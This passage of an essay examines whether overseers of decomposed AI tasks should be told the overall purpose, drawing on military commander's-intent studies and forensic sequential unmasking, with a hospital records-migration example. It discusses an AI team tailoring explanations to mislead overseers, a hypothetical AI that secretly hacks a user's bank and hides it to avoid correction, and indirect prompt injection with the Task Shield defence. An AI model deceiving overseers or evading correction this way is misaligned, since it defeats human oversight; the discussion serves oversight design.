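Even a fixed statement of the purpose does not remove the danger completely. If the AI team knows what the overseers have read, it can write its explanations to fit, for example by adding a comment to the script that deleting empty fields will prevent doctors from misreading them. Knowing the purpose may also lead an overseer to read more. The nurse's answer about the allergy field came from outside the approved set of inputs, though it was true and useful. An overseer who could not ask such questions would be harder to mislead, but she would benefit much less from knowing the purpose.

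### The price of a narrow view

Christiano accepts that low-bandwidth overseers would lose some abilities. His example, which he credits to the researcher Wei Dai, is translation. A person who has read thousands of French sentences with their English translations can translate a new one well without being able to explain how. Splitting the sentence so that no translator sees all of it lowers the quality, and splitting it further may leave overseers who know no French and can only suggest looking words up in a dictionary.

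Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) extends the same problem to cooperation itself. Being helpful, like translating, may be a skill people can use only when they see the whole request and the person making it. Overseers who see only small pieces would then lose some of their understanding of what a request means, as well as some of their skill in carrying it out. Dai expects them to be too literal, because someone with a shallow grasp of language often does not notice that a sentence is ambiguous. The hospital's overseer made much the same mistake when she took "remove every field that holds no value" literally.

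Christiano answers that overseers can get the missing knowledge from outside, for example by consulting a human translator. Dai doubts that this avoids the problem. An attack could reach an outside expert who is shown large pieces and corrupt the advice, but an expert who is shown only small pieces cannot use what he or she knows.

Their disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. Dai asks about an AI that, when a user tells it to make money, secretly hacks into the user's bank because it does not know the user would object. Christiano considers this incompetence. He thinks developers can probably avoid it, and that people would still be able to correct the system if it happened. He most wants to rule out an AI that deliberately prevents correction, for example by hiding the theft because it knows the user would stop it.

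On that view, a few faults like the deleted allergy fields may be worth accepting to get overseers that nobody can turn against the hospital. The faults are easier to accept if someone finds them before a doctor prescribes penicillin. A commenter on Dai's post wrote that overseers with more information could be competent but open to corruption, while tightly restricted ones could be trustworthy but incompetent. The commenter did not know whether any level of restriction in between would leave overseers both competent and trustworthy enough.

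Restricting overseers does not guarantee good behaviour from the group, either. Christiano gives the example of splitting "What should I do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, but together they can produce an AI that pursues its own imperfect guess about the user's wishes and sees correction as an obstacle. Someone has to notice that the two questions should not be combined, and an overseer who sees only one cannot do that.

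Some tasks may still be possible to judge when they are split into very small parts. Christiano describes a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One says that it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and defends this with simpler claims about lines and angles. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, even though the judge never sees the whole picture. Three rounds are not much evidence, though, and whether a picture shows a cat has a definite answer, unlike whether something is "safe for patients".

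Other participants in these discussions doubted that AI built with low-bandwidth overseers could keep up with AI built under fewer restrictions. One thought it unlikely and preferred to filter out dangerous inputs instead. Another was more hopeful that explicit step-by-step reasoning could outperform intuition with a large enough budget, but came to expect that the pieces would have to be tiny and would need an enormous amount of structure to connect them. Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between high and low bandwidth. Christiano added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution, his main procedure for splitting up the reasoning, could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

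Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he realised that it relied on low-bandwidth overseers. He still saw good reasons to study high-bandwidth ones. They might be safe enough for limited tasks over a limited time, and people can build and test them now. If high-bandwidth overseers cannot do a job with all the information they have time to read, overseers who see less will not be able to do it either.

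## The case for telling part of it, or telling it later

The arguments for telling overseers the purpose and for withholding it can both be right. An overseer may need the purpose to catch some faults but be easier to mislead once she knows it. Someone who accepts both arguments might tell each overseer only part of the purpose, turn it into a question for her to answer, reveal it after her first verdict, or tell only a few overseers who see the whole project.

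### Military writers who reject a fixed rule

In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Hill and Niemi argue that the U.S. military has been wrong to treat mission command as the best approach in general. Hill was a professor at the U.S. Army War College and Niemi an Army colonel. They propose "flexive command", in which commanders ask how they should command in the situation they face, and mission command is one possible answer.

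Army doctrine claimed that military history favoured mission command. Hill and Niemi reply that the Macedonian and Roman empires relied on infantry formations, the phalanx and the maniple, that would have fallen apart if the men inside them had made independent decisions. They also doubt that a shared intent makes officers act alike, because officers vary in ability and will do different things with the same intent. These differences help when an army needs new ideas. In Normandy, a soldier thought of fitting tanks with a nose-plate that could burst through hedgerows, and it soon became standard. But the differences are harmful when units have to act together.

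Under flexive command, who decides depends on the pace of decisions, the complexity of the problems, the difficulty of communicating, and the consequences of failure. Fast decisions and poor communications favor letting people on the spot decide, while difficult problems and grave consequences favor passing the decision up. The Apollo 13 crew, for example, could not work out on their own how to improvise an air filter, so they turned to engineers on the ground.

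At the hospital, these considerations conflict. The nurse who knows what an empty field means works far from the managers, so there is reason to settle the matter near the bottom of the tree. But a mistake could kill a patient, the migration can wait a day, and messaging the overseer above takes almost no effort. A sensible compromise would be to tell the script's overseer enough to notice a problem and let the overseer above her decide what to do.

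Hill and Niemi rely on historical examples, and they admit that their idea is new and gives little guidance on what to do. Their idea is also more about who should decide than about who should know the aim. *Balancing Between Operating by Instructions and Operating by Intent*, from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), also leaves the choice open and warns that better communications may tempt commanders to centralise.

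In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the Army War College, Matei and Reed (2025) say that an army should deliberately keep information uneven. Detailed reports should go up from the field, and short statements of intent should come down. They call this structured information asymmetry. They cite a review which found that decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. In their fictional opening scene, a Ukrainian captain receives one alert about an armoured column while analysts at headquarters study the whole battlefield.

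Under Matei and Reed's scheme, the captain would still know his commander's intent but would be given less detail. At the hospital, the overseer would get the two sentences about patients but not the other overseers' findings. Matei and Reed have little evidence that AI can manage such a system well. In one simulation they cite, AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11 minutes to 7.7, but the faster decisions were not necessarily better.

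### The aim one or two levels up

Applied to a task tree, the U.S. Army's rule that intent should reach two levels down would mean telling each overseer the aim of the task directly above her piece, and perhaps of the task above that. The Army's rule is a minimum, but here overseers would also be told no more than that.

How much this limit hides depends on the depth of the tree. In the hospital's small tree, the aim one level up is only to get the cleaned records to load. The aim two levels up is the purpose of the whole task, so the limit hides nothing from the script's overseer.

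A six-level tree in which every task splits into five has 3,906 overseers, one for each task. If each of them learns the aims of the two levels above, only the 31 overseers nearest the top know the purpose of the whole task. The rest know something narrower, which can be easier to apply. "Keep everything the old record shows about allergies" is more useful to someone checking a script than "treat patients safely". This arrangement also helps with secrecy and limits how much each overseer has to read.

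But somebody has to write the narrower aims, and the six-level tree needs 781 of them, one for every task that splits. If the AI that splits the tasks also writes the aims, it gains hundreds of chances to influence the overseers, and a manager is unlikely to check all 781 carefully.

Telling an overseer part of the purpose can also mislead her. Suppose the hospital's tree had another level, so that the script was part of "tidying the patient details", which was part of "cleaning the records". Both aims are about tidy data, and neither mentions doctors. An overseer who knows only her criterion may suspect that she is missing something, but if she has also read these two aims, she may believe she knows why the empty fields must go and approve their deletion more confidently.

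The hospital could reduce this danger by telling overseers that the aims are incomplete and giving them someone to ask. It could also tell them which results the work they oversee could damage, however far up the tree those results belong, instead of choosing what to share by level. Whoever selects those results would still have to foresee that a cleaning script could affect a prescription.

### The purpose as a question

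Another option is to turn the purpose into a question that the overseer must answer about her piece. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a security system for AI agents around such a question. It protects against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page that tells the agent to send its notes to a stranger. Instead of trying to recognise harmful instructions, Task Shield checks whether each instruction helps with something the user wants:

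1. A language model lists the instructions in the user's own messages. These become the goals.
2. It then lists the instructions in the agent's plans and in anything the agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page.
3. It gives each of these instructions a score from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each goal, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is 0, the system warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. If the agent was about to use a tool, the system prevents it.

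In tests on GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the most effective kind of attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. GPT-4o is now old, and comparing Task Shield with no defence does not isolate the benefit of knowing the user's goals.

The same question is good at finding steps that do not belong in the task, but it would miss the allergy fault, because removing empty fields is part of moving the records and so contributes to the goal. *No More, No Less* (2026) reconstructs the scoring instructions for such a check. A necessary step scores 1.0, a reasonable intermediate step scores 0.5, and anything the user did not ask for scores 0. By this standard the faulty script would probably score 1.0. A script that protected patients by writing "not asked" in the empty allergy fields might score 0, because nobody asked for that.

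The hospital would do better to ask, "Does this step make anything unclear that a doctor could have learned from the old record?" The overseer cannot answer that from her criterion alone and has to look for lost information.

A narrower question could even keep the purpose hidden. "Does any field mean something when it is empty?" would send her to the nurse without mentioning doctors or safety. Matei and Reed describe a military system that works somewhat like this. Commanders choose the three to five questions that matter most to their decisions, and the system divides them into smaller ones. Software with fixed rules can detect damage to a bridge, while people and AI work together on harder questions, such as whether the enemy is changing its posture.

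Fixed questions take little time to read, and the hospital can test them in advance. The answers are also clear to the overseer who combines them. But the hospital loses some of the ideas its overseers might have had on their own.

A partial briefing also has to include whatever the overseer is asked to check the work against. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) includes instructions for an AI verifier that checks each step of an agent's work. The verifier must judge whether the result matches what the user requested, but the only inputs listed in the instructions are the result, the step from the plan, and a technical description of the tool. Unless the step repeats the user's request, the verifier has to guess what the user wanted.

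A more serious objection is that whoever splits the task can't write questions about problems they haven't thought of. If nobody at the hospital realised that an empty field could matter, nobody would write a question about it. Something like this probably happened in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where splitting up cases of possible deception did not improve accuracy.

Someone who knows the purpose but did not help split the task could write the questions instead, but might still miss the same danger. Broader questions give overseers more room to report faults that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to answer. "Does this step serve the goal?" could easily be one of the questions on which Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree. The question about what a doctor could learn is a reasonable compromise, but it reveals almost as much as stating the purpose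 would.

### A verdict first, then the purpose

Forensic scientists have a procedure for handling information that an examiner needs but that could bias her. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) explains that the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first studying each one separately. A government review concluded that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake.

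Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and documents what she finds, without seeing the suspect's print.
2. She records how confident she is in her analysis.
3. She sees the suspect's print as late as possible.
4. She may then revise her analysis within set limits, and she documents every change.

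An earlier version, from 2008, allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues thought this too loose, because a documented change can still result from bias. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. When an examiner changes something she was sure about, they also suggest extra checks, such as a review by a colleague who has not seen the suspect's print. A laboratory could even forbid such changes.

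The hospital's overseer would first judge the script by her criterion and record "approve, certain". She would then read the two sentences about patients, ask the nurse about empty fields, and want to reject the script. If the hospital forbade changes to confident verdicts, the fault would get through.

This rule suits fingerprint examiners better than overseers, because an examiner answers the same question before and after she sees the suspect's print. An overseer who learns the purpose has a new question to answer. The script still does exactly what its instructions say, so her first verdict was correct. The hospital should therefore keep that verdict, "follows its instructions, certain", and let her add a second, "safe for patients, doubtful, because an empty allergy field means 'not asked'", so that the overseer above her can see both.

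The hospital might also let the overseer withdraw an approval on her own but require a second opinion before she withdraws a rejection, because an AI team trying to mislead her would usually want approval. If the script filled the empty allergy fields with "not asked", she would first reject it for breaking its instructions. After reading the purpose, she could recommend the script to the overseer above her but not approve it alone.

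Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, stresses that sequential unmasking is more about ordering information than withholding it. He would let police share their theory with a crime scene investigator once she has formed her own. He also describes how one briefing can undermine several checks. If police tell both the investigator and the pathologist that a death was a homicide, both may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A badly written statement of purpose could similarly mislead all 31 overseers in a tree. If they record their verdicts before reading it, the hospital will at least have 31 verdicts that it did not influence.

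Quigley-McBride and colleagues offer a worksheet for deciding when to reveal each piece of information. A laboratory rates the information from 1 to 5 on how strongly it could bias, how subjective it is and how irrelevant it is, and information with high ratings should come late or not at all. They suggest ratings of 4, 3 and 5 for another examiner's conclusion, and 5, 1 and 5 for the knowledge that someone's case depends on the result. For an overseer, the equivalents are a colleague's approval and the stakes of the verdict. The purpose of the whole task could well bias her too, but it is highly relevant to the faults she might miss, so she should probably learn it after her first look.

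The main drawback is that the overseer must judge every piece twice. A false statement of purpose could still mislead her the second time, although the record would show that she changed her mind after reading it. She may also be reluctant to revise a verdict she has already marked "certain".

The hospital could also use the record to count how often learning the purpose changes a verdict, which nobody has measured for subtask overseers. Some verdicts would change just because of the second look, so the hospital would need to give another group a second look without the purpose and compare how often verdicts change in each group.

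Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, one of the researchers who proposed linear sequential unmasking. He modelled what happens when irrelevant context leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence, and found that it can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The objection is stronger for overseers, because the purpose is often relevant to their work. But Thompson's point still matters, because an overseer who knows that patients are at risk might reject more scripts of every kind without getting better at telling safe ones from dangerous ones.

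Researchers also disagree about how large the problem is in forensic science. A 2014 paper by Langenburg and colleagues tended to play it down, but *Do observer effects matter* criticises that paper, partly for a scoring method that appeared subjective. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that more laboratories now use sequential unmasking, but few have published accounts of how they do it.

### A few overseers who know everything

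The hospital could also give most overseers only their criteria and give a few people both the purpose and the whole record of the work. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes a similar division in crime laboratories, where case managers know the full context and examiners receive only what they need for their analysis. Thompson's project studied this and other methods in bloodstain and handwriting analysis.

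Unlike the overseer at the top of the tree, these informed overseers would see the old records, the scripts, the new records and the screens, and could follow one patient's record all the way through. They would find that an allergy field left blank in the old database appeared as "none known" on the doctor's new screen, without anyone having to predict that the cleaning script was the dangerous piece.

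But they could follow only a small share of the records. If 2% of patients have an empty allergy field, a random sample of 50 records has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. Rarer faults need larger samples, and an informed overseer still has to notice the difference when a faulty record comes up.

This arrangement protects most overseers from a misleading statement of purpose, but it gives up the chance that one of them will notice something while looking closely at her own piece. It is almost the reverse of what Matei and Reed recommend. Both arrangements send detail upwards, but Matei and Reed would send the intent down to everyone.

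The informed overseers would be obvious targets for an AI team that wanted a bad script approved. The team would have only a few people to persuade, and those people read far more material than a low-bandwidth overseer, including explanations the team wrote. If the informed overseers could overrule everyone else, deceiving one of them might be enough.

The hospital can limit the damage by letting informed overseers stop work but not approve anything that another overseer has rejected. An attacker who deceived them could then only keep them from stopping the work, and the script would still need approval from overseers who had never seen the misleading material. The hospital could also choose the records at random, so that the AI team could not prepare particular ones for inspection. With only a few informed overseers, it could train and test them more thoroughly than it could 3,906.

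Thompson's project also studied blind re-examination, in which a second examiner repeats key judgements without the context the first had. When an informed overseer at the hospital wants to stop a script, she could use this method by asking a colleague who does not know the purpose, "What does an empty allergy field mean in the old database?" If the colleague also finds that it means "not asked", the objection no longer depends on the overseer's word alone.

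An attacker could still use informed overseers to block good work, perhaps by planting false signs of danger. The other overseers might also become careless if they assume that someone better informed will catch what they miss.

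## Do subordinates who are told the purpose act on it?

Telling overseers the purpose, whether in full, in part or after a first verdict, helps only if they use it. Some evidence on this comes from armies, which have given subordinates written statements of purpose for decades. Researchers have occasionally checked what the subordinates did when a plan went wrong. The officers in these studies were directing imaginary battles rather than judging other people's work, but their instructions no longer fit the facts, and they had someone else's aim to guide them in deciding what to do.

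### An exercise with four battalions

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, describe an exercise with four U.S. Army battalions. Shattuck taught behavioural science at West Point, and Woods studied complex control systems at Ohio State University. Two of the battalions had tanks, one was mechanised infantry and one was cavalry. Each supplied its commander and four company commanders, who are the next level down. The exercise went as follows:

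1. Each battalion commander received an order from a brigade, the level above, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent.
2. The company commanders had another week to write their orders and explain them to the battalion commander.
3. The researchers wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its task easily and had to decide what to do next.
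4. The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then responded on camera, thinking aloud.
5. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his own.

The surprises resemble two that Ryan imagined: the flank attack that makes a plan irrelevant and the open route to the bridge. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders and did not know that the exercise was about intent.

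Sixteen company commanders each responded to two surprises, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods then discounted six of those. In three, the company commander had misread the information and stayed where he was, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. The other three were quite different from the expected response, but the battalion commander accepted them because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of all responses.

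This is a poor result for people who had every chance to understand the intent. They had spent a week with the order, had explained their plans to the person who wrote it, and were not under fire. The researchers had checked that each intent statement contained enough information to deal with both surprises.

The 34% figure is imprecise, though. Even if the 32 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. The same four battalion commanders wrote all the orders and judged all the responses, so the responses were not independent and the uncertainty is larger.

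The exercise also can't show how much the intent statements helped, because every company commander received one. Without the statements, the match rate might have been 10%, in which case they more than tripled it, or the same 34%, in which case they made no difference. The three accidental matches show that an officer can reach the expected answer without understanding the intent.

### What the successful officers did

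The company commanders who matched first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Those who did not match generally did not mention the intent.

Consulting the intent may have led officers to the right answer. But an officer who has already understood the situation is also more likely to see that the intent is relevant, so good officers may consult the intent and find the right answer without the first causing the second.

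Some of the unsuccessful officers made mistakes that no statement of purpose could have prevented. One decided to move his company to a new position without enough time, so the enemy would have attacked it from the side on the way. Others ignored information they had received about enemy units. A few wanted more information before acting. In some cases an officer and his battalion commander also disagreed about what a standard military term meant. If the two understand "delay" differently, a clear intent that includes the word can still lead to the wrong action.

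The most worrying mistake was that some officers stuck to their assigned mission even when an important event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield endangered the aim of the whole battalion. They had a statement of intent, which is supposed to prevent this.

Woods had seen a similar pattern in nuclear power plants. In 1987 research with O'Brien and Hanes, he distinguished two kinds of error that operators make when events depart from the procedures. Some keep following the rules after circumstances have changed, while others adapt without the knowledge they need to do it well. Knowing the purpose could help with both, since it gives the first group a reason to stop following the rules and the second group a goal to guide their changes. But it can't help operators in the first group until they notice that the rules no longer fit.

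People often need to depart from procedures, too. In another 1987 study, Roth, Bennett and Woods watched technicians use an expert system, a computer program that guided them through a problem step by step. In 78% of cases, solving the problem correctly required departing from the planned path.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match more often. Armies would expect the opposite, because they believe shared understanding grows with time. But sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a company commander can spend 21 months in a battalion without hearing much about how his commander thinks.

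### One right answer or several

The Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, objects to how Shattuck scored the responses. Battalion commanders had to judge whether a company commander's response matched the one they had in mind. Stewart thinks the better test is whether the response fell within the limits of the battalion commander's intent.

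Suppose a battalion commander wants to keep the enemy out of a town, and a flood closes the road that one company is guarding. The battalion commander expects the company to move to the next road, but the company commander stays where he is and directs artillery at that road. Either response might keep the enemy out of the town. The company commander's response is a failure by Shattuck's method but could be a success by Stewart's.

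Stewart takes the distinction from the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes. In a "problem-solving" army, a good subordinate finds the particular solution the intent points to. In a "problem-bounding" army, subordinates may choose their own solution within the limits set by the intent. Alberts and Hayes regarded the U.S. Army as problem-solving and the British Army as problem-bounding, and thought that orders in problem-bounding armies were often only a third as detailed.

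The theory behind the second approach comes from two Canadian researchers, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare a commander's intent to an iceberg. The part above the water is what the commander states. The much larger part below consists of unstated expectations that the commander assumes everyone understands. The full intent allows many acceptable solutions, and the commander will have thought of only some of them.

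Shattuck and Woods's description of intent is closer to Stewart's than their scoring was. They write that subordinates rely on the intent statement "to bound the space of acceptable solutions". But they also want subordinates to respond as the commander would if he could see what they see, and they scored subordinates by this second standard.

The standard used could change the result a lot. If the three responses that were "along the right lines" count as successes, the total rises from 11 to 14 out of 32, or 44%. Nobody has checked how many of the 15 rejected responses also fell within the intent. If all of them did, the total would be 29. That is very unlikely given the mistakes that Shattuck and Woods describe, but some may have been sensible alternatives.

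But a response within the commander's intent can still cause trouble. Stewart accepts that coordination is easier when subordinates respond as their commander expects. An original solution may expose a neighbouring company that is relying on the battalion commander's prediction. The stricter score is therefore right when other people have to plan around the decision, and the looser one is fairer when they don't.

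### What commanders write in their intent statements

Subordinates can act on a purpose only if their commander has told them what it is, but many statements of intent contain little about it.

Gary Klein, an American researcher who studies decision-making, collected 97 intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. American officers at two Army schools disagreed about what an intent statement should contain. Some thought it needed two elements and others five, and some wanted a structured process while others wanted an informal one.

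Klein had also studied 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California. With the help of experienced officers, he sorted their contents into seven categories, including the purpose of the mission, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, and outcomes to avoid. He then counted how many statements contained something in each category.

Almost all of them, 34 of 35, described the desired outcome. Only eight gave the purpose of the mission, by which Klein meant the higher-level goals it served. Details of the plan took up more than a third of the text, although the plan already appeared elsewhere in the same order.

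So in 27 of the 35 cases, an officer could have read the intent statement carefully without learning what the mission was for. Klein suggested that commanders may have left out the higher purpose because the exercise hardly had one, since nobody was playing the division or corps above the brigade. Stewart offers another explanation, which he admits is speculative. American commanders may have expected subordinates to carry out a particular plan, in which case the subordinates had little use for the wider context.

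Purpose came seventh in the American statements but ranked higher in surveys of other armies. When the Australian researcher P. J. Murphy asked 76 Australian officers to rate the parts of an intent statement, the purpose of the mission came third out of eight. In a British survey of 103 military personnel, by Molloy and colleagues, it came fourth. But the survey respondents were describing what a statement ought to contain, while the Americans were writing real ones under exercise conditions. American officers might have ranked purpose as high if surveyed.

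In another survey, A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American officers the same question, whether their assigned task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80% of the British officers chose the higher commander's intent, and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40% chose the intent and about 30% chose the task. This fits Stewart's explanation, but a simpler one is that American intent statements may have mostly repeated the plan, which would have given American officers less reason to value them.

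A brigade commander who trained at the National Training Center took pride in writing clear statements of intent. One began well by stating the purpose, which was to protect the rear of the corps and the arrival of further forces. But most of the rest listed which hill each unit should seize, which route it should block and where it should destroy the enemy. A unit that failed at its listed task would therefore have failed to achieve the intent, even if it had found a better way to protect the corps.

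Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander was annoyed and answered that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force "will not be able to get through". His answer was arguably a better statement of intent than the one he had written, because the battalion commander learned from it what depended on him and could have used that knowledge even if the plan had changed.

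In Captain Joel Dotterer's *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, observers at the Army's Combat Maneuver Training Center report the same tendency further down the chain of command. Company commanders often gave such lengthy guidance under the heading of intent that it was hard to tell the intent from the plan. Some had copied the style and contents of the battalion and brigade statements. Others had received several conflicting missions and tried to cover them all.

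Dotterer blames these statements for poor results in the exercises but gives no figures. His remedy is to have commanders complete the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must...". This would shorten the statements, but they might still lack a purpose, because a commander could finish the sentence with "take the hill" and leave out the reason for taking it.

Angus Fletcher, a professor who studies storytelling, and Tom Gaines, an Army officer, would require commanders to give the reason for an order. In *The Commander's Path to Victory*, published by the Modern War Institute, they reduce a commander's intent to two sentences, one for the critical action and one for why it matters. Their example is "Take that hill", followed by "To provide cover for that unit below." An officer who knows the reason can choose a different hill if it offers better cover, or take no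 hill if the unit below has already moved on.

Fletcher and Gaines want each leader to pass down a smaller version of the same two sentences. In their example, a team leader learns that the team must fire on the hill so that other teams can capture it. A soldier on the team then learns that the machine guns need a steady supply of ammunition so that the gunners can keep firing. But this explanation leaves out the unit below the hill, so a soldier who sees that unit leave can't tell from the instructions that it matters.

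Fletcher and Gaines write that the Army has long found it hard to put commander's intent into practice. They base their advice on watching special operations teams and say they tested it in scientific trials with soldiers and civilians, but they give no results.

### Experiments on how to state the intent

Experiments have done more than field exercises to compare ways of stating intent. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested two kinds of statement in a simulated law enforcement task. One gave subordinates values for deciding which actions came first, and the other specified the actions the commander preferred. When the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates given the values agreed more closely with their commander about what to do.

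Suppose a police commander can either tell officers to surround a building and wait, or tell them that the safety of bystanders comes first, then the arrest, then the evidence. If the suspect runs out of the back door into a crowd, the order to surround the building is no longer useful, but knowing the priorities still helps the officers choose between chasing the suspect and clearing the street.

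Winner and colleagues measured agreement by asking the commander and the subordinates to rank several courses of action, and then calculating the correlation between the two rankings. One common way to do this uses the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the correlation, n is the number of actions, and d is the difference between the two ranks that an action received. Suppose there are four actions and the subordinate agrees with the commander about all of them except that the top two are the other way round. Two actions then differ by one rank each, so Σd² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and completely reversed rankings give −1.

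A ranking is a fairer test than Shattuck's, because a subordinate who prefers another option gets credit for seeing that the commander's favourite is a good one. It still measures agreement with the commander, who could be wrong. The result is evidence that aims and priorities remain more useful than instructions when the mission changes, as Ryan's advice to name results would suggest. Everybody in the experiment received some form of intent, so we don't know how either group would have compared with people who received none.

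The wording of a statement of intent may matter as well as its contents. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, gave teams in a computer game one of two intent statements. Teams whose statement expressed the goal authoritatively did significantly better on measures of how well they worked together. Hayne and colleagues had expected this because they thought people remember an authoritative goal more clearly. Here too, both groups had a statement of intent, so the comparison doesn't show whether having one helps.

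In one experiment, 237 undergraduates fought in a simple tank simulation in 79 three-person teams. The researchers varied how leaders briefed their teams, whether the teams had trained in working together, and how unfamiliar the battlefield was. Both the briefings and the training affected how team members understood the task, and this understanding in turn improved their communication and performance. Unlike the ranking experiment, this one measured how well the teams fought. But a leader's briefing can include much more than a purpose, so the benefit may have come from other information.

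If commanders leave more unstated than they state, a better-written statement will help only so much, and they will also have to talk to their subordinates. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) describes a test of one way to do this, with 166 soldiers in 49 small teams. One member of each team acted as the company commander and led a discussion of imaginary situations, changing the details with "what if" questions and asking the others to explain their answers.

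One sample situation was personal rather than tactical. The commander's intent is "Mission first. People always." A soldier comes back from leave and reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting with other men in a bar. Participants discuss what should happen next, and whether their answer would change if the comrade were about to go on leave himself. People can agree with the intent and still disagree about this, and the discussion is meant to bring out such disagreements while they are harmless.

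After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, the subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leader's more closely than before. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Orvis and colleagues also noticed that some leaders ran the discussion much better than others.

The study had no control group, so the improvement might have come from answering the same kind of questionnaire twice, or from an hour of talking about anything. The researchers had formed some teams from strangers that day, and strangers may have had more to learn about one another than members of a real company would. The soldiers also did not have to act on what they had learned. Shattuck's company commanders had also talked to their battalion commanders when explaining their plans, but two-thirds of the company commanders' responses still failed the strict test. Explaining a plan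 may reveal fewer misunderstandings than discussing what to do when it fails, but nobody has compared the two.

### The Sinai campaign of 1956

Real campaigns are much harder to learn from than exercises. Israel's invasion of the Sinai in 1956 is a good example, because General Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli forces, later criticised the way he had given orders.

Dayan described orders that told a unit commander very little and left nearly all of the method to him. He could point to the Suez Canal on a map and say that this was the target and this was the route. The commander had 48 hours to get there and was not to ask for more men, weapons or vehicles, because there were none.

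Israel won the campaign, but its brigades did not coordinate their movements. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan wrote that without a strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure [was] limitless," and concluded that he had relied too much on improvisation and flexibility.

People who favour tighter control can fairly cite this as evidence against mission command. But mission command requires a commander to give the aim and the reason, and the order Dayan described contains a place, a route and a deadline but no reason. A brigade commander who knows only that he must reach the canal in two days has no particular cause to stop and help somebody else on the way. If he had known what the whole army needed to achieve and how the other brigades contributed to it, he might have joined the fight.

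A statement of purpose might not have changed what happened. The brigade commanders may have known far more than the order contained, from planning meetings or from each other, and stayed out of the fight for their own reasons. Better radio contact or a firm order from Dayan might have worked just as well. The campaign is good evidence that an army can go wrong when it gives subordinates freedom without coordination, but it is poor evidence about what subordinates do when they know the purpose, because it is unclear how much of it these commanders knew.

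### Why campaigns are hard to compare

The Sinai campaign attracts attention because something went wrong and a famous general explained why. Most military examples are chosen in a similar way. A writer starts with a striking victory or a disaster, looks back at the orders, and finds the cause there.

Victories alone can't show whether explaining a commander's intent helps an army win. Suppose a historian finds that commanders explained their intent in eight of ten famous victories. If they also did so in eight of ten defeats, the victories are no evidence that it helped. To test whether it helps, a historian would have to choose campaigns before looking at the results, and include armies that lost after their commanders explained the purpose and armies that won without being told it.

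It is also hard to establish what an army told its soldiers, because its manuals may not match its practice. Stewart gives the example of the British Army in the Second World War, which was notoriously slow and rigid. Its 1935 regulations were so modern that one writer thought the German tank commander Heinz Guderian would have been proud of them, so classifying the army by its manuals would put it in the wrong group. The U.S. Army has had a similar gap between doctrine and practice. General Wesley Clark, who led NATO's forces in the Kosovo war, wrote that the American military had always aspired to give mission-type orders but had seldom managed it. In Iraq a few years later, a British brigadier found American commanders and staff at all levels "reluctant to deviate from precise instructions".

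Subordinates may also prefer detailed orders. Stewart points out that people tend to want precise direction, especially when the risks are high, unless they have been trained otherwise. If things go badly, an officer who knows the purpose is more likely to be blamed if he departed from his orders than if he followed them. The old Prussian army tried to stop officers from using obedience as an excuse. According to one story, when a major defended a mistake by saying that he had obeyed an order, Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey.

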